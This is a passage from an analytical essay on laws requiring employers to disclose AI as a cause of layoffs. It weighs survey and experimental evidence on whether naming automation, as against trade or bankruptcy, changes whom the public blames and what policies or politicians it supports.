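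The criticism is weakest when someone other than the worker reads the notice. A Swedish firm that plans to lay off at least five people at one site within three months must first report the number and the reason to the public employment service. It then negotiates with the unions over whom to lay off and submits the list of names an average of about two and a half months after the first report. Cederlöf and colleagues found that workers who later lost their jobs began searching harder for work after that first report, before they received their own notices. They evidently heard about the cuts without being notified individually, though the study can't show whether the reason mattered or only the news that cuts were coming.

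Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds. She doesn't expect people to master the rules of every institution that affects them, so she argues that they should have free access to experts, such as welfare caseworkers and union representatives. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single worker could.

American workers have fewer experts to read these notices for them. Fewer than a tenth of those in the private sector belong to a union, so for most, the only experts who will see a layoff notice work for a state or local agency. California's notices will go to the area's workforce board, which could use the list of automated functions to choose which courses to pay for. Workers could benefit from this even if they never read the list themselves. If the board learns in March that a voice assistant will replace 270 phone agents in May, it has two months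 to find them places in training for work that the assistant can't do.

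## Whom and what the public blames for lost jobs

Whatever voters think about AI, a workforce board can use a notice that names automation. But the political case for disclosure depends on voters, because its fourth premise is that the public now blames the wrong causes for lost jobs. If people already blame the right causes, there is no mistake for disclosure to correct.

Blame involves three separate questions: what caused the loss, who is responsible for it, and what anyone should do about it. A notice can correct mistaken beliefs only about the cause. The phone agent might think that AI caused her layoff, hold her employer responsible because it chose to buy the voice assistant, and want the government to pay for retraining. Her neighbor might agree about the cause but blame the company that developed the assistant, and want less immigration so that fewer people compete for the remaining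 jobs.

### What people think caused the losses

Most of the research concerns factory work. *Misattributed blame* (Wu, 2021) cites an estimate that productivity gains from new technology accounted for more than 85 percent of the American manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2010, and trade for 13 percent. Yet *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (Mutz, 2021) reports that as of 2018 public discussion attributed these losses mainly to trade.

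The 85 percent figure depends partly on how one counts, as did AI's share of the 370 jobs cut at the call center. A factory that automates because cheap imports are pushing down its prices loses jobs to both trade and automation. People who blamed trade for all the losses were exaggerating the effect of a real cause.

Mutz also ran two survey experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, which showed randomly chosen respondents different texts and compared their answers. Whether people attributed job losses to trade or to automation affected how much they supported trade, how upset they were, and whether they believed tariffs could bring the jobs back. Even a single job lost to trade gave white Americans a stronger sense of national superiority. So beliefs about the cause of job losses can influence people's politics, at least in the minutes after they read about it.

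Wu argues that workers threatened by machines often turn against foreigners instead. Wu matched the jobs of 2,652 respondents in the 2016 American National Election Studies, a national survey, to published estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation. People in riskier jobs were more hostile to immigration and to trade agreements. Compared with a similar person whose job had no risk, someone whose job was certain to go to a computer had about 58 percent higher odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration and about 38 percent higher odds of giving a more hostile one on trade agreements. Views on offshoring, the transfer of jobs abroad, did not clearly differ with risk, possibly because 70 percent of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

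The pattern also held among teachers, restaurant servers and others whose work doesn't compete with imports, so self-interest is less likely to explain their views on trade. It could still explain restaurant servers' views on immigration, because immigrants compete for those jobs.

The survey had no question about what people thought threatened their jobs, so the idea that they blamed the wrong cause is an inference. Both relationships shrank by roughly half once Wu accounted for education, party, attitudes toward other ethnic groups and similar differences. Unmeasured differences might explain some of what remained. People also took the survey only once, so it can't show whether anyone became more hostile as the risk to their job grew.

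In 2016, only three of 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Now, 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country (Gallup, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53 percent said they worried about AI putting them or someone in their household out of work (Konduparty, 2026).

Some people may now blame AI too much. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believe that they or someone they know lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI, and adds that research suggests the true share of such losses is smaller. The young people in the poll could still be right, because many people can know the same laid-off worker. By July, employers had attributed 112,713 of the year's job cuts to AI, or about one for every 1,400 American workers. If those cuts were spread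 evenly, someone who knows 450 workers would have a 27 percent chance of knowing at least one person affected. Many of those polled, however, are probably guessing about why a friend was let go.

To test the premise directly, researchers would have to ask people about particular layoffs and compare their answers with the employers' planning documents. Nobody seems to have done this. The evidence supports the premise much better for factory jobs lost before 2018 than for the jobs of phone agents and claims handlers today.

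### Whom they hold responsible

People can agree on what caused a layoff and still disagree about whose fault it was. *Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger, 2021) describes how newspapers covered General Motors' factory closures. The financial and industry press focused on the company's savings and on government policy. Local papers said more about how workers and unions responded, while political outlets recalled President Trump's promises to save American jobs. In Canada, papers reported a backlash against both the Conservatives, for decisions during the 2008 bailout, and the Liberals, who were in power when the company announced the closures. These accounts are all compatible with the same cause, and a notice naming automation would leave readers just as free to decide whom to blame.

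In an experiment reported in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) asked 2,977 Americans to read a short article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workers. Some versions said that machines would replace the workers, and one gave no cause. Of the people who read the version without a cause, 84 percent said that firms should be responsible for helping the workers. More than 70 percent said the government should be, 64 percent said the workers themselves, and 56 percent said charities and similar groups.

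Naming automation as the cause barely changed people's answers about firms. When the article gave no cause, about 36 percent said firms are justified in replacing workers with robots that do better work at lower cost. When it named automation, about 40 percent said so. The rest of each group preferred limits on how many jobs a business can automate. Most people evidently think an employer owes something to the workers it replaces, even though many of them don't think it was wrong to replace them.

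Polls from 2026 seldom ask people to divide the blame among employers, AI developers and the government. The closest results are secondhand. torre.news' *Americans concerned over AI amid cost-of-living crisis* describes a poll in which 58 percent wanted the government to prioritize helping workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, while 20 percent would prioritize innovation, even if it eliminated American jobs. A comment on the forum Hacker News quotes what appears to be the same poll, in which 55 percent agreed with a statement that tech companies' earnings from AI should be limited and that the companies should be "held financially responsible" when AI eliminates American jobs.

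That statement combines two demands, so someone who only wants to limit profits might well agree with it. "Tech companies" is also ambiguous, because it can include both AI suppliers and employers that lay people off. The phone agent's employer bought its voice assistant from a tech company, but Amazon both develops AI and lays off its own staff.

People want the government to help workers displaced by AI. In a Milken Institute and Harris poll that Fortune (2026) describes, 80 percent of Americans wanted it to start preparing programs for these workers now, and 68 percent felt they were facing the transition to AI entirely alone. Among lower-wage workers, 67 percent want the government to provide job training, but 56 percent say it isn't prepared to handle AI, according to Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026). CBS News also found that most Americans doubt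 government policy will ensure that AI is used appropriately. If AI layoffs increase and these programs don't appear, some of the anger could fall on politicians who had no part in any firm's decision to automate.

### The same layoffs with different causes

In *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) tested whether the cause of a layoff affects what people want from politicians. They asked 3,505 Americans to imagine that a company in their area was laying off 1,000 employees. Each respondent read one of three reasons, chosen at random: the company was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology, or going bankrupt. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed that political leaders should prevent such layoffs and how good various kinds of politician would be at preventing them.

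The table shows how average ratings differed from those for bankruptcy.

| Cause of the layoffs | Leaders should prevent them | Politicians with authoritarian traits | Politicians with populist traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshoring | +1.42 | +0.23 | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Automation | +0.85 | +0.06 (could be chance) | +0.06 (could be chance) |

Baccini and colleagues describe the first column as increases of 14 and 9 percentage points. These are changes in average agreement as a share of the 10-point scale, not changes in the share of people who wanted politicians to act. Respondents wanted leaders to prevent automation, though less strongly than they wanted them to prevent offshoring. This contradicts some scholars' assumption that people see automation as a natural event outside politics.

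The result for authoritarian traits has received the most attention, but the effect is small. Average ratings were 5.01 for bankruptcy, 5.06 for automation and 5.23 for offshoring. Respondents were also judging which politicians would be best at preventing layoffs, and someone might think a leader who ignores the rules could stop a factory from moving abroad without wanting such a leader. One of the three traits was doing "whatever it takes" for local constituents even if it upsets people elsewhere, which is also true of quite a few ordinary members of Congress. That trait and a willingness to use force accounted for most of the effect.

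These figures suggest that the effect of naming automation depends on what people would otherwise have assumed. Learning about the voice assistant might make people a little less angry at politicians if they had suspected that the call center was moving abroad, but angrier if they had thought it was losing customers.

An earlier experiment by the economists Di Tella and Rodrik gave a similar ranking. As Ladreit summarizes it, job losses from trade greatly increased support for protection from imports, while losses from automation had relatively small effects on support for either protection or payments to workers. But their comparison group read about no job losses, so the results combine people's reactions to the losses and to the cause.

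Ladreit's design avoids this problem because everyone read about the same layoffs. Only the stated cause differed, which is close to what a disclosure law would do. On average, naming automation had no clear effect on support for retraining, financial aid, taxes on firms, regulation, tariffs or immigration limits. The exception was respondents who said they had previously lost a job to a robot or to foreign competition. They were more likely than others to favor tariffs and immigration limits when the article gave no cause, but not when it named automation.

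This is the best experimental evidence for the fourth premise, because it suggests that some people blame foreigners for lost jobs when nobody tells them the cause. But it comes from a subgroup within a study whose main result was no effect, and such findings often fail to reappear in later studies. It is also somewhat at odds with three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, which found that evidence about automation didn't change people's views on trade or immigration, as Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports.

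### Whether people misunderstand the cause or prefer a different remedy

Voters could know that machines take more jobs than imports do and still prefer tariffs. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) offer an explanation in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*. In their model, citizens can support two responses to job losses: a policy that blocks the cause, such as a tariff or a limit on automation, and payments to the people who lose out. Many citizens also want their country to produce as much as possible for itself. A tariff keeps production at home, but limits on automation work against that goal in a country that exports advanced technology. These citizens therefore prefer to let American firms automate and to support payments for the workers who lose out.

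To test the model, Chaudoin and Mangini gave 3,154 Americans a realistic article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. The article blamed either technology or relocation, and the technology or new location was either American or foreign. Participants then rated three responses from 0 to 100. The table shows how participants divided their total support among the three, using the estimates for people surveyed in October 2020.

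| Cause given in the article | Unemployment benefits | Tariffs on cars | Limits on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American technology | 39.5% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| Foreign technology | 37.4% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Move to another state | 37.7% | 32.8% | 29.4% |
| Move abroad | 36.4% | 33.8% | 29.8% |

As the model predicts, the share favoring benefits was largest when American technology was to blame, and the share favoring limits on automation was largest when the technology was foreign. But dislike of foreigners alone would produce much the same pattern, so the results don't show that people are thinking about exports.

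The similarity between the rows matters more for disclosure. People who read that American machines had replaced the workers still gave tariffs 32 percent of their support, barely less than people who read that the jobs had gone abroad. The article had just told them the cause, so this is hard to explain as a mistake about it, although some of them hadn't taken it in. At the end of the survey, only 63 percent could identify the main cause of the layoffs, while 97 percent remembered the industry. Readers of a real layoff announcement may well do worse, since they aren't paid to read it.

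Promises to protect workers from automation and AI also draw less support than promises to protect them from offshoring or changes in what consumers buy. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) compared these promises in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation* by showing people in ten countries excerpts from candidates' speeches. Some excerpts added populist language, some added both populist and ethno-nationalist language, and some added neither. Workers who felt vulnerable to technology, however, found every version of the message appealing, so people who recognize that technology threatens their jobs can still be drawn to a candidate who also attacks foreigners.

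### Judging AI and trade by their effects

Respondents in these experiments mostly learn why jobs disappear, but little about what happens to prices or whether new jobs appear. They have to imagine the rest, and may do so differently for a robot than for a factory in Mexico. A *conjoint experiment* addresses this by specifying several features of each scenario and varying each feature at random. One scenario might involve AI, a 10 percent fall in prices and a 5 percent fall in employment, while another might involve offshoring, level prices and no change in employment. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate the effect of each one. If people approve of 60 percent of the scenarios with falling prices and 45 percent of those with level prices, the price cut raises approval by 15 percentage points, on average across the other features.

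Magistro, Borwein and colleagues used this method with 6,000 Americans and Canadians in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. In both AI and offshoring scenarios, people cared at least as much about changes in prices as about changes in employment. They preferred AI to offshoring, and American Democrats did so most clearly. But the similar responses to the two suggest that AI has no special protection from political backlash, which political scientists define as a turn against governments, firms or groups after economic harm. If AI destroys jobs without making anything cheaper, people may judge it as harshly as they have judged trade.

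This result conflicts less with the studies by Baccini and colleagues and others than it first appears to. The cause matters most when people know little else about a layoff, and it seems to matter less once they know the effects. People who read a layoff notice learn the cause and the number of jobs lost, but not whether insurance or phone service got cheaper, so they are in the situation where the cause matters most.

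Public opinion outside North America also seems to depend on AI's effects. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, report on a survey in 11 countries in spring 2024. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created jobs. People seem to object more to job losses that benefit nobody than to those that increase profits. People on the left wanted stricter rules than those on the right, but the effects on employment changed opinions across the political spectrum, including among supporters of the radical right.

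People's policy preferences also vary with how they expect AI to affect work. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Borwein, Magistro and others, who asked roughly 6,000 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect wages, prices, product quality and jobs. The researchers used *latent class analysis*, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found four types of belief. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining.

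In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, Magistro divides people into "complementers", who think AI will make workers more productive, and "substituters", who think it will replace them. Both groups can support retraining, which was the most popular policy in every party, ahead of more regulation and a larger safety net. But substituters are more likely than complementers to favor taxes on robots and restrictions on immigration.

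The last finding is a serious problem for the political argument. The people most convinced that AI takes jobs are also more likely to want fewer immigrants, while the argument's supporters hope that voters who blame AI will stop blaming immigrants. This correlation doesn't show that either belief causes the other, but someone who thinks AI replaces workers might reason that scarce jobs should go to citizens. That reasoning may be unkind, but it doesn't depend on a mistake that a layoff notice could correct.

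### Why automation drew less blame than trade

Politicians have said far more about trade than about automation. Donald Trump had mentioned trade or tariffs in at least 528 tweets by April 2020, and automation, robots or technology in 29, according to Chaudoin and Mangini. Hillary Clinton's campaign website mentioned automation six times in the whole 2016 election, and Wu says she was the only major candidate to acknowledge it. Politicians focus on trade partly because it has an obvious remedy. A candidate can promise a tariff or a border wall in one sentence, but few voters in 2016 would have welcomed a promise to make factories less efficient.

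Trade also has a foreign beneficiary, which automation usually lacks. In an earlier draft, Baccini and co-authors found that people reacted most strongly to offshoring if they believed it hurt more white workers, so the reaction may have as much to do with group identity as with lost income. A factory that closes and reopens abroad is also easier to photograph than a robot that takes over one task at a time.

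Finally, people liked technology and did not expect to lose their own jobs to it. In a 2011 survey that Wu cites, only 6.9 percent of Americans thought that more emphasis on developing technology would be a bad thing. In 2016, two-thirds of Americans expected that within 50 years machines would do much of the work that people do, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist. In 2022, Ladreit found that reading about automation made people more worried about American jobs in general but not about their own.

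Generative AI has weakened several of these explanations. Chief executives now announce that AI will let them employ fewer people, and data centers are at least as easy to photograph as an empty factory. Garekar (2026) reports in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* that residents of towns near Philadelphia have put up signs opposing data centers. The companies that sell AI are also identifiable beneficiaries, even if they aren't foreign.

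People are also less fond of AI. In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57 percent said that AI was moving too fast and 2 percent that it was moving too slowly. Seventy percent of the lower-wage workers whom Axios describes would stop the development of AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs. Workers' confidence in their own job security has declined more slowly. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 percent of workers worried about technology making their jobs obsolete, seven percentage points more than a year earlier but far below the 79 percent who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country.

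These polls show that worry has increased, but not that voters now react to AI layoffs as they do to offshoring, because nobody asked the same people about both. Most experiments that compared automation with other causes of the same layoffs took place before ChatGPT came out, and the automation in them was usually factory machinery. According to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), Baccini and co-authors plan to study reactions to new AI next. Until someone does, it would be unwise to assume that naming AI as the cause of layoffs in 2027 will provoke as little anger as naming robots did in 2022.

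It is also unclear which party would benefit from that anger. Konduparty reports that 61 percent of Democrats worry that someone in their household will lose a job to AI, compared with 47 percent of Republicans. Yet complementers lean liberal and substituters lean conservative, and Democrats showed the clearest preference for AI over offshoring. These questions differ, since a person can prefer AI to offshoring and fear both. Views, which Magistro calls "still very malleable", may also be changing as the Trump administration promotes AI.

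### Robots and votes for the radical right

Places and workers exposed to robots have moved toward the radical right, which is surprising if automation provokes so little anger in experiments. One study that Wu cites found that exposure to robots helped swing the 2016 presidential election to Trump. Another linked the threat of automation to support for radical-right parties in 11 Western European countries. Ladreit notes that in a third, support for the radical left also rose, but much less. Chaudoin and Mangini knew of only one study that found a shift toward mainstream politicians instead.

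These studies use real votes, which matter more than answers about an imaginary layoff, and compare places or occupations with more and less exposure to automation. But robots are most common in manufacturing regions, which also face competition from imports and are likely to lose jobs to offshoring. Researchers can adjust for trade only as well as they can measure it, and some firms automate because of foreign competition. Avina (2025) gives another reason for caution. It compared Americans' views on trade, immigration and foreign affairs with several measures of how globalization had affected the places where they live, and found limited support for the common claim that local conditions shape opinion.

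If the relationship is real, misplaced blame would explain it. Respondents in experiments react mildly when they are told that a machine took the jobs. Actual workers often don't know the cause, so they blame immigrants or imports and vote accordingly. The respondents in Ladreit's study who favored tariffs only when they didn't know the cause fit this explanation well. If this explanation is right, disclosure could do a good deal of political good, because workers would learn why the jobs were lost, as respondents in the experiments do.

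But the votes could have other causes. Losing a job is much worse than imagining that a stranger has lost one, so mild answers in a survey may not predict what people do after months without work. People might also know why they lost their jobs and still turn to the radical right because they have lost their standing in the community. If so, telling them the cause would not change their votes.

*What is Work For* (Jacobs 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26 percent of workers valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits. A third mainly valued the work itself, 23 percent the company of others, and 17 percent recognition and prestige. One-fifth said they would stay in their jobs even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary. This may help explain why welfare payments, which replace only income, haven't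 stopped displaced workers from drifting toward populist parties.

The workers who cared mainly about pay were the most negative about AI's political effects and the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions. But in the other groups, expecting AI to harm jobs in their own industry was more strongly linked to pessimism about politics and to seeing the political system as "rigged". The survey can't show which came first. People who already distrust politics may also expect the worst from AI. Jacobs, who works at Oxford and at the AI developer Google DeepMind, acknowledges this possibility for a similar result on pay.

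For these workers, a layoff notice that names AI could make the loss harder to bear. A claims handler who was proud of her judgment might rather hear that her firm had lost a client than that a program now does what she spent twenty years learning. She would know the real cause from the notice, but she might still conclude that the system is rigged, this time in favor of the companies that build and buy the software.

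## Whether telling people that AI was the cause changes the political reaction

No study seems to have measured how people's politics change when an employer officially tells them that AI caused a layoff, because the disclosure laws are too new. No employer in New York cited AI on a layoff notice in the first year after the state added a checkbox for it. Connecticut's rule had applied for about a month when Americans voted in the November 2026 midterms, and California's should take effect in January. The fifth premise, that correcting people's beliefs about the cause improves the political response, therefore depends on indirect evidence.

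The closest research on real votes concerns layoff notices that don't have to give a cause. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* uses about 85,000 notices under the WARN Act to compare counties where firms announced sizable layoffs with similar counties in the same state. After the announcements, Republicans lost votes and Democrats gained a smaller number, so turnout fell. Incumbents did no worse than usual, and there was no clear change in who won. People evidently react to news of a layoff even when the notice doesn't explain it, and stating the cause might strengthen, weaken or redirect that reaction.

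Researchers could test this once California has published a few years of notices. They could compare votes near layoffs that employers attributed to automation with votes near equally large layoffs attributed to other causes. But employers choose what to report, and a call center that automates employs different people from a factory that loses a contract. A state could run a more reliable test by mailing news of a layoff to nearby residents, stating the cause in a randomly chosen half of the letters, and surveying all the recipients a few months later.

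### Predictions about everyone's jobs

Most experiments so far have told people about AI's effects on work in general. The largest, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the fall of 2024. Some read one of three versions of a statement by a fictional politician. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced version combined the two. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions, each matching a version of the statement.

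Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Petition that clearly lost support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change | None |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | The optimistic one (−3.4) |
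| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | The pessimistic one (−2.3) |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes people less likely to act, but this was true only of the balanced and optimistic statements. The pessimistic statement is the most like a layoff notice. People who read it wanted more government action but were about as willing to sign a petition as before, and they weren't clearly more willing to sign even the petition that repeated what they had just read.

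These reactions may not lead to much action or last long. About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the three statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy views. However, the second survey was much smaller, and in the meantime Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed. The statements also included a politician's promises to act, which a layoff notice would not, so the 6.7 points combine reactions to the prediction and to the promises.

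Telling people that AI replaces workers may also affect their attitudes toward democracy. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Granulo, Raff and Fuchs gave 1,202 Britons and 1,200 Americans one of two scenarios, in which AI either replaces human labor or creates new jobs. People who read about replacement reported more erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI than those who read about new jobs.

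This result counts against the fifth premise, but less than it first appears to. Comparing a gloomy forecast with a hopeful one can't show whether the first lowered trust or the second raised it. A phone agent who isn't told that AI took her job also won't be told instead that AI is creating jobs. She will probably hear about a restructuring or a lost client, and nobody has compared the effects of those explanations with the effect of naming AI. In LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests that it could help to tell people that AI's future isn't predetermined and that they can shape it through democratic choices. A notice that reports a final decision may well give the opposite impression.

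### Changing beliefs without changing demands

Baobao Zhang's three studies bear more directly on the political argument for disclosure. Evidence about automation didn't change people's views on trade and immigration. According to Ladreit, it did correct their views of the threat from automation, so they hadn't ignored it. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports that the evidence also didn't increase support for preparing workers for new technology. Zhang told Axios that right-wing populism is "not only an economic story" and that people may feel threatened by immigrants and foreign workers for other reasons.

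In March 2024, Zhang and Anil Menon surveyed 2,440 Americans and told some of them that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that these forecasts hardly changed support for retraining and a basic income. Only the 2060 date clearly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it the most believable. People may take an employer's statement about a layoff that has already happened more seriously than a forecast, so this experiment probably understates how much a notice could worry them.

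Ladreit's experiment is a better guide because it varied only the stated cause of a layoff. It found no average effect, and its results are precise enough to make it unlikely that naming automation reduced support for tariffs and immigration limits by more than about 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). A smaller effect could still matter in a close election, but it would be far below the full standard deviation that separated Democrats and Republicans on immigration.

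Supporters of disclosure can point to the exception, respondents who said a robot had once taken their job. When the article gave no cause, their support for immigration limits was 0.42 standard deviations higher than that of other respondents. When the article named automation, the gap was 0.16. Ladreit concludes that mistakes about the cause of job losses explain part of the hostility to trade and immigration that follows automation.

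The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Ladreit tested each gap separately but not the difference between them, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. Among people who said a foreign worker had taken their job, naming automation didn't shrink the gap on immigration (0.25 when no cause was named, 0.26 when automation was). The gap did shrink in another group, which had first read that the American government ranks among the world's most effective. The result is also hard to interpret because people who say a robot took their job aren't wrong about why they lost it. At most, the article corrected their guess about why strangers had lost theirs.

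A layoff notice also leaves out any benefits of automation. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 8,000 people in four English-speaking countries read about a firm introducing new technology. Some read only about lost jobs and wages, while others also read about possible new jobs and lower prices. The second group considered the firm's decision fairer, especially when the description was vague. But both groups supported the same policies, with retraining the most popular. A notice that gives only the number of jobs lost might make people think worse of a firm without changing what they want from the government.

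### When the news is about one's own job

People react more strongly to news about their own work. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years. The average answer was about 35 percent. They then told half of the workers the average estimate for their occupation and how it compared with their own. A cook who had said 10 percent might learn that other cooks said 47 percent on average.

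Workers who learned that the estimate was at least 50 points higher than their own wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher than workers who received no information. They also rated their chance of joining a union 9.3 points higher and placed themselves somewhat further to the left. Their intentions to retrain or change occupation did not clearly change, which gives little reason to expect that a layoff notice would lead people to retrain.

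Populist attitudes, such as hostility to experts and elites, did not change either. Among workers who received no information, those who feared automation most were much more populist than those who feared it least. If fear had caused this difference, frightening people should have made them more populist. Something else, such as a general distrust of institutions, may lead people both to fear automation and to dislike elites. In that case, correcting their beliefs about automation would do little to change their politics.

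This is the most encouraging experiment for the fifth premise, at least for readers who favor unions and redistribution. But the workers still had their jobs, and the information they were given was only other workers' guesses, although Golin and Rauh told some participants that it came from expert economists. Bad news also seemed to make people less inclined to vote. A notice might have similar effects on the 270 phone agents replaced by software, but the experiment can't show how it would affect their far more numerous neighbors.

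A field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, suggests that a decision notice would not change people's politics. In February 2023, researchers invited American workers to apply for a $3 task that supposedly required seeing "the bigger picture". Three days later, workers learned whether they had got it or would do a $1 task instead, and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had decided. The researchers had actually assigned the tasks at random, and both groups did the same work.

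Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. Some complained that an algorithm couldn't know how they would perform. Yet in a survey several days later, which appeared to come from a different employer, the workers assigned by the algorithm were no more opposed than others to letting algorithms help decide matters like parole, food stamps and police patrols. Even those the algorithm had turned down were no more opposed.

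The researchers also varied what the workers read during the task. Positive expert comments about AI's effects on society made workers more willing to let governments use it, and negative comments made them less willing in some areas, such as deciding where to enforce building rules. Workers changed their minds even when the comments contradicted their earlier views, but they did not revise their opinions of AI after an algorithm had judged them personally.

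Losing $2 is very different from losing a job, and the survey asked about government policy, not votes. If the result applies to layoffs, Calder's employee might be furious about the program that ranked her 290th and still not connect it with politics. There would still be a reason to tell her, because she could use the notice to contest the ranking.

### Which belief the notice replaces

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about automation and jobs. The findings reduced worry overall, but they changed demands for policy in opposite directions depending on what people already believed. The political reaction to a layoff notice that names AI could also depend on readers' prior beliefs.

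In the experiment by Baccini and colleagues, agreement that political leaders should prevent the layoffs was 14 points higher when the cause was offshoring than when it was bankruptcy, and 9 points higher when the cause was automation, where a point is one percent of the answer scale. Suppose the call center's notice persuades 20 percent of the people in its area that AI was the cause. On these figures, if they had all thought the jobs were moving abroad, average demand for intervention would fall by 1 point (0.20 × (9 − 14)). If they had all thought the company was going bankrupt, it would rise by 1.8 points (0.20 × 9).

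| What the 20 percent believed before | Change in demand for intervention |
|---|---|
| The jobs were moving abroad | −1.0 point |
| The company was going bankrupt | +1.8 points |
| Half believed each | +0.4 points |
| AI was already taking the jobs | None |

Suppose everyone who changes their mind had believed one of the first two explanations. The notice would then reduce demand for intervention only if at least about 64 percent of them had blamed offshoring. Call centers often move abroad, so a notice at one might reduce demand slightly. Few people would suspect an insurer of sending its claims department overseas, so the same notice at Calder would probably increase demand.

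These figures are based on the assumptions that people react to a real layoff as they did to an imaginary one, and that those who change their minds are typical and give up the old belief completely. They also depend on AI provoking the same reaction as "new technology" did in the survey, in the winter of 2021–22. The last assumption is that the notice only changes beliefs about a layoff people already knew about, which is unlikely because some readers will first learn of the layoff from it. Even 20 percent may be too high, because most of the public will never see the notice.

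The same method gives an even smaller effect on support for politicians with authoritarian traits. If 20 percent switched from blaming offshoring to blaming automation, the average rating of such politicians would fall by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 10. This suggests that disclosure would do little to reduce support for them.

Other beliefs about the cause of a layoff could matter more. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) found that, of the causes they tested, only bad management made people want larger payments to the workers. A notice that leads people to blame AI instead of incompetent managers could therefore reduce sympathy for the workers. Baccini and colleagues didn't test layoffs that people blame on immigrants, so there is no comparable estimate for the former Calder employee in the political argument, who blames immigration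 until she learns about the software.

Many laid-off workers may already suspect AI. In a survey of 1,000 laid-off Americans by Resume Genius, a résumé-writing website, 53 percent believed that AI or automation had played a role in their layoff. That included 22 percent who said their employer had confirmed it and 31 percent who only suspected it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026). The 53 percent figure is far higher than in the Gallup and Verasight surveys, and people who respond to a résumé site's survey may not be typical. But if suspicion is at all common, a notice will often confirm what workers already believe, or contradict it if the employer names another cause. Some workers will trust their own suspicion over a notice that contradicts it.

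### When the government certified the cause

The United States government has officially identified the cause of layoffs before. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, a group of workers could ask the Labor Department to investigate their layoff. The department certified the group if imports or a move abroad had "contributed importantly" to it. The law defined this as a cause that is important but not necessarily more important than any other, which is close to California's wording, "in substantial part". The program stopped certifying new groups in July 2022.

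The political scientist Yotam Margalit used records from this program in a 2011 article on presidential elections. He found that incumbent presidents lost more support when local jobs were lost to foreign competition, especially offshoring, than when as many were lost for other reasons. Between 2000 and 2004, however, the drop in support was smaller where the government had certified more of the affected workers for help. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You later found a similar pattern in the 2016 election, with less support for Trump where more of these workers had received assistance.

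Certification brought retraining and extra income support along with an official explanation, and voters may have responded to that help rather than to the explanation. The economist Benjamin Hyman estimated that workers who retrained through the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who didn't. California's notice comes with no such help, so Margalit's result is better evidence for helping displaced workers than for telling them why they lost their jobs.

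Helping workers may do less to reduce the backlash against automation than against trade, since research cited by Jacobs found that welfare payments did little to soften the backlash against earlier technological change. This doesn't contradict Margalit's findings, because Margalit studied trade and a program for particular workers, whereas a general welfare system may not make anyone feel that the government has recognized their loss.

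The comparison fails in other ways too. Government investigators decided whether trade was the cause, which gave workers some reason to believe the finding, but in California the employer decides. Workers also had to apply for certification, and those with a union or a helpful state agency were probably more likely to do so. Places with many certified workers may therefore have differed politically from the start. Finally, workers certified as losing their jobs to foreign competition could blame someone abroad, whereas a notice citing software suggests a culprit much closer to home.

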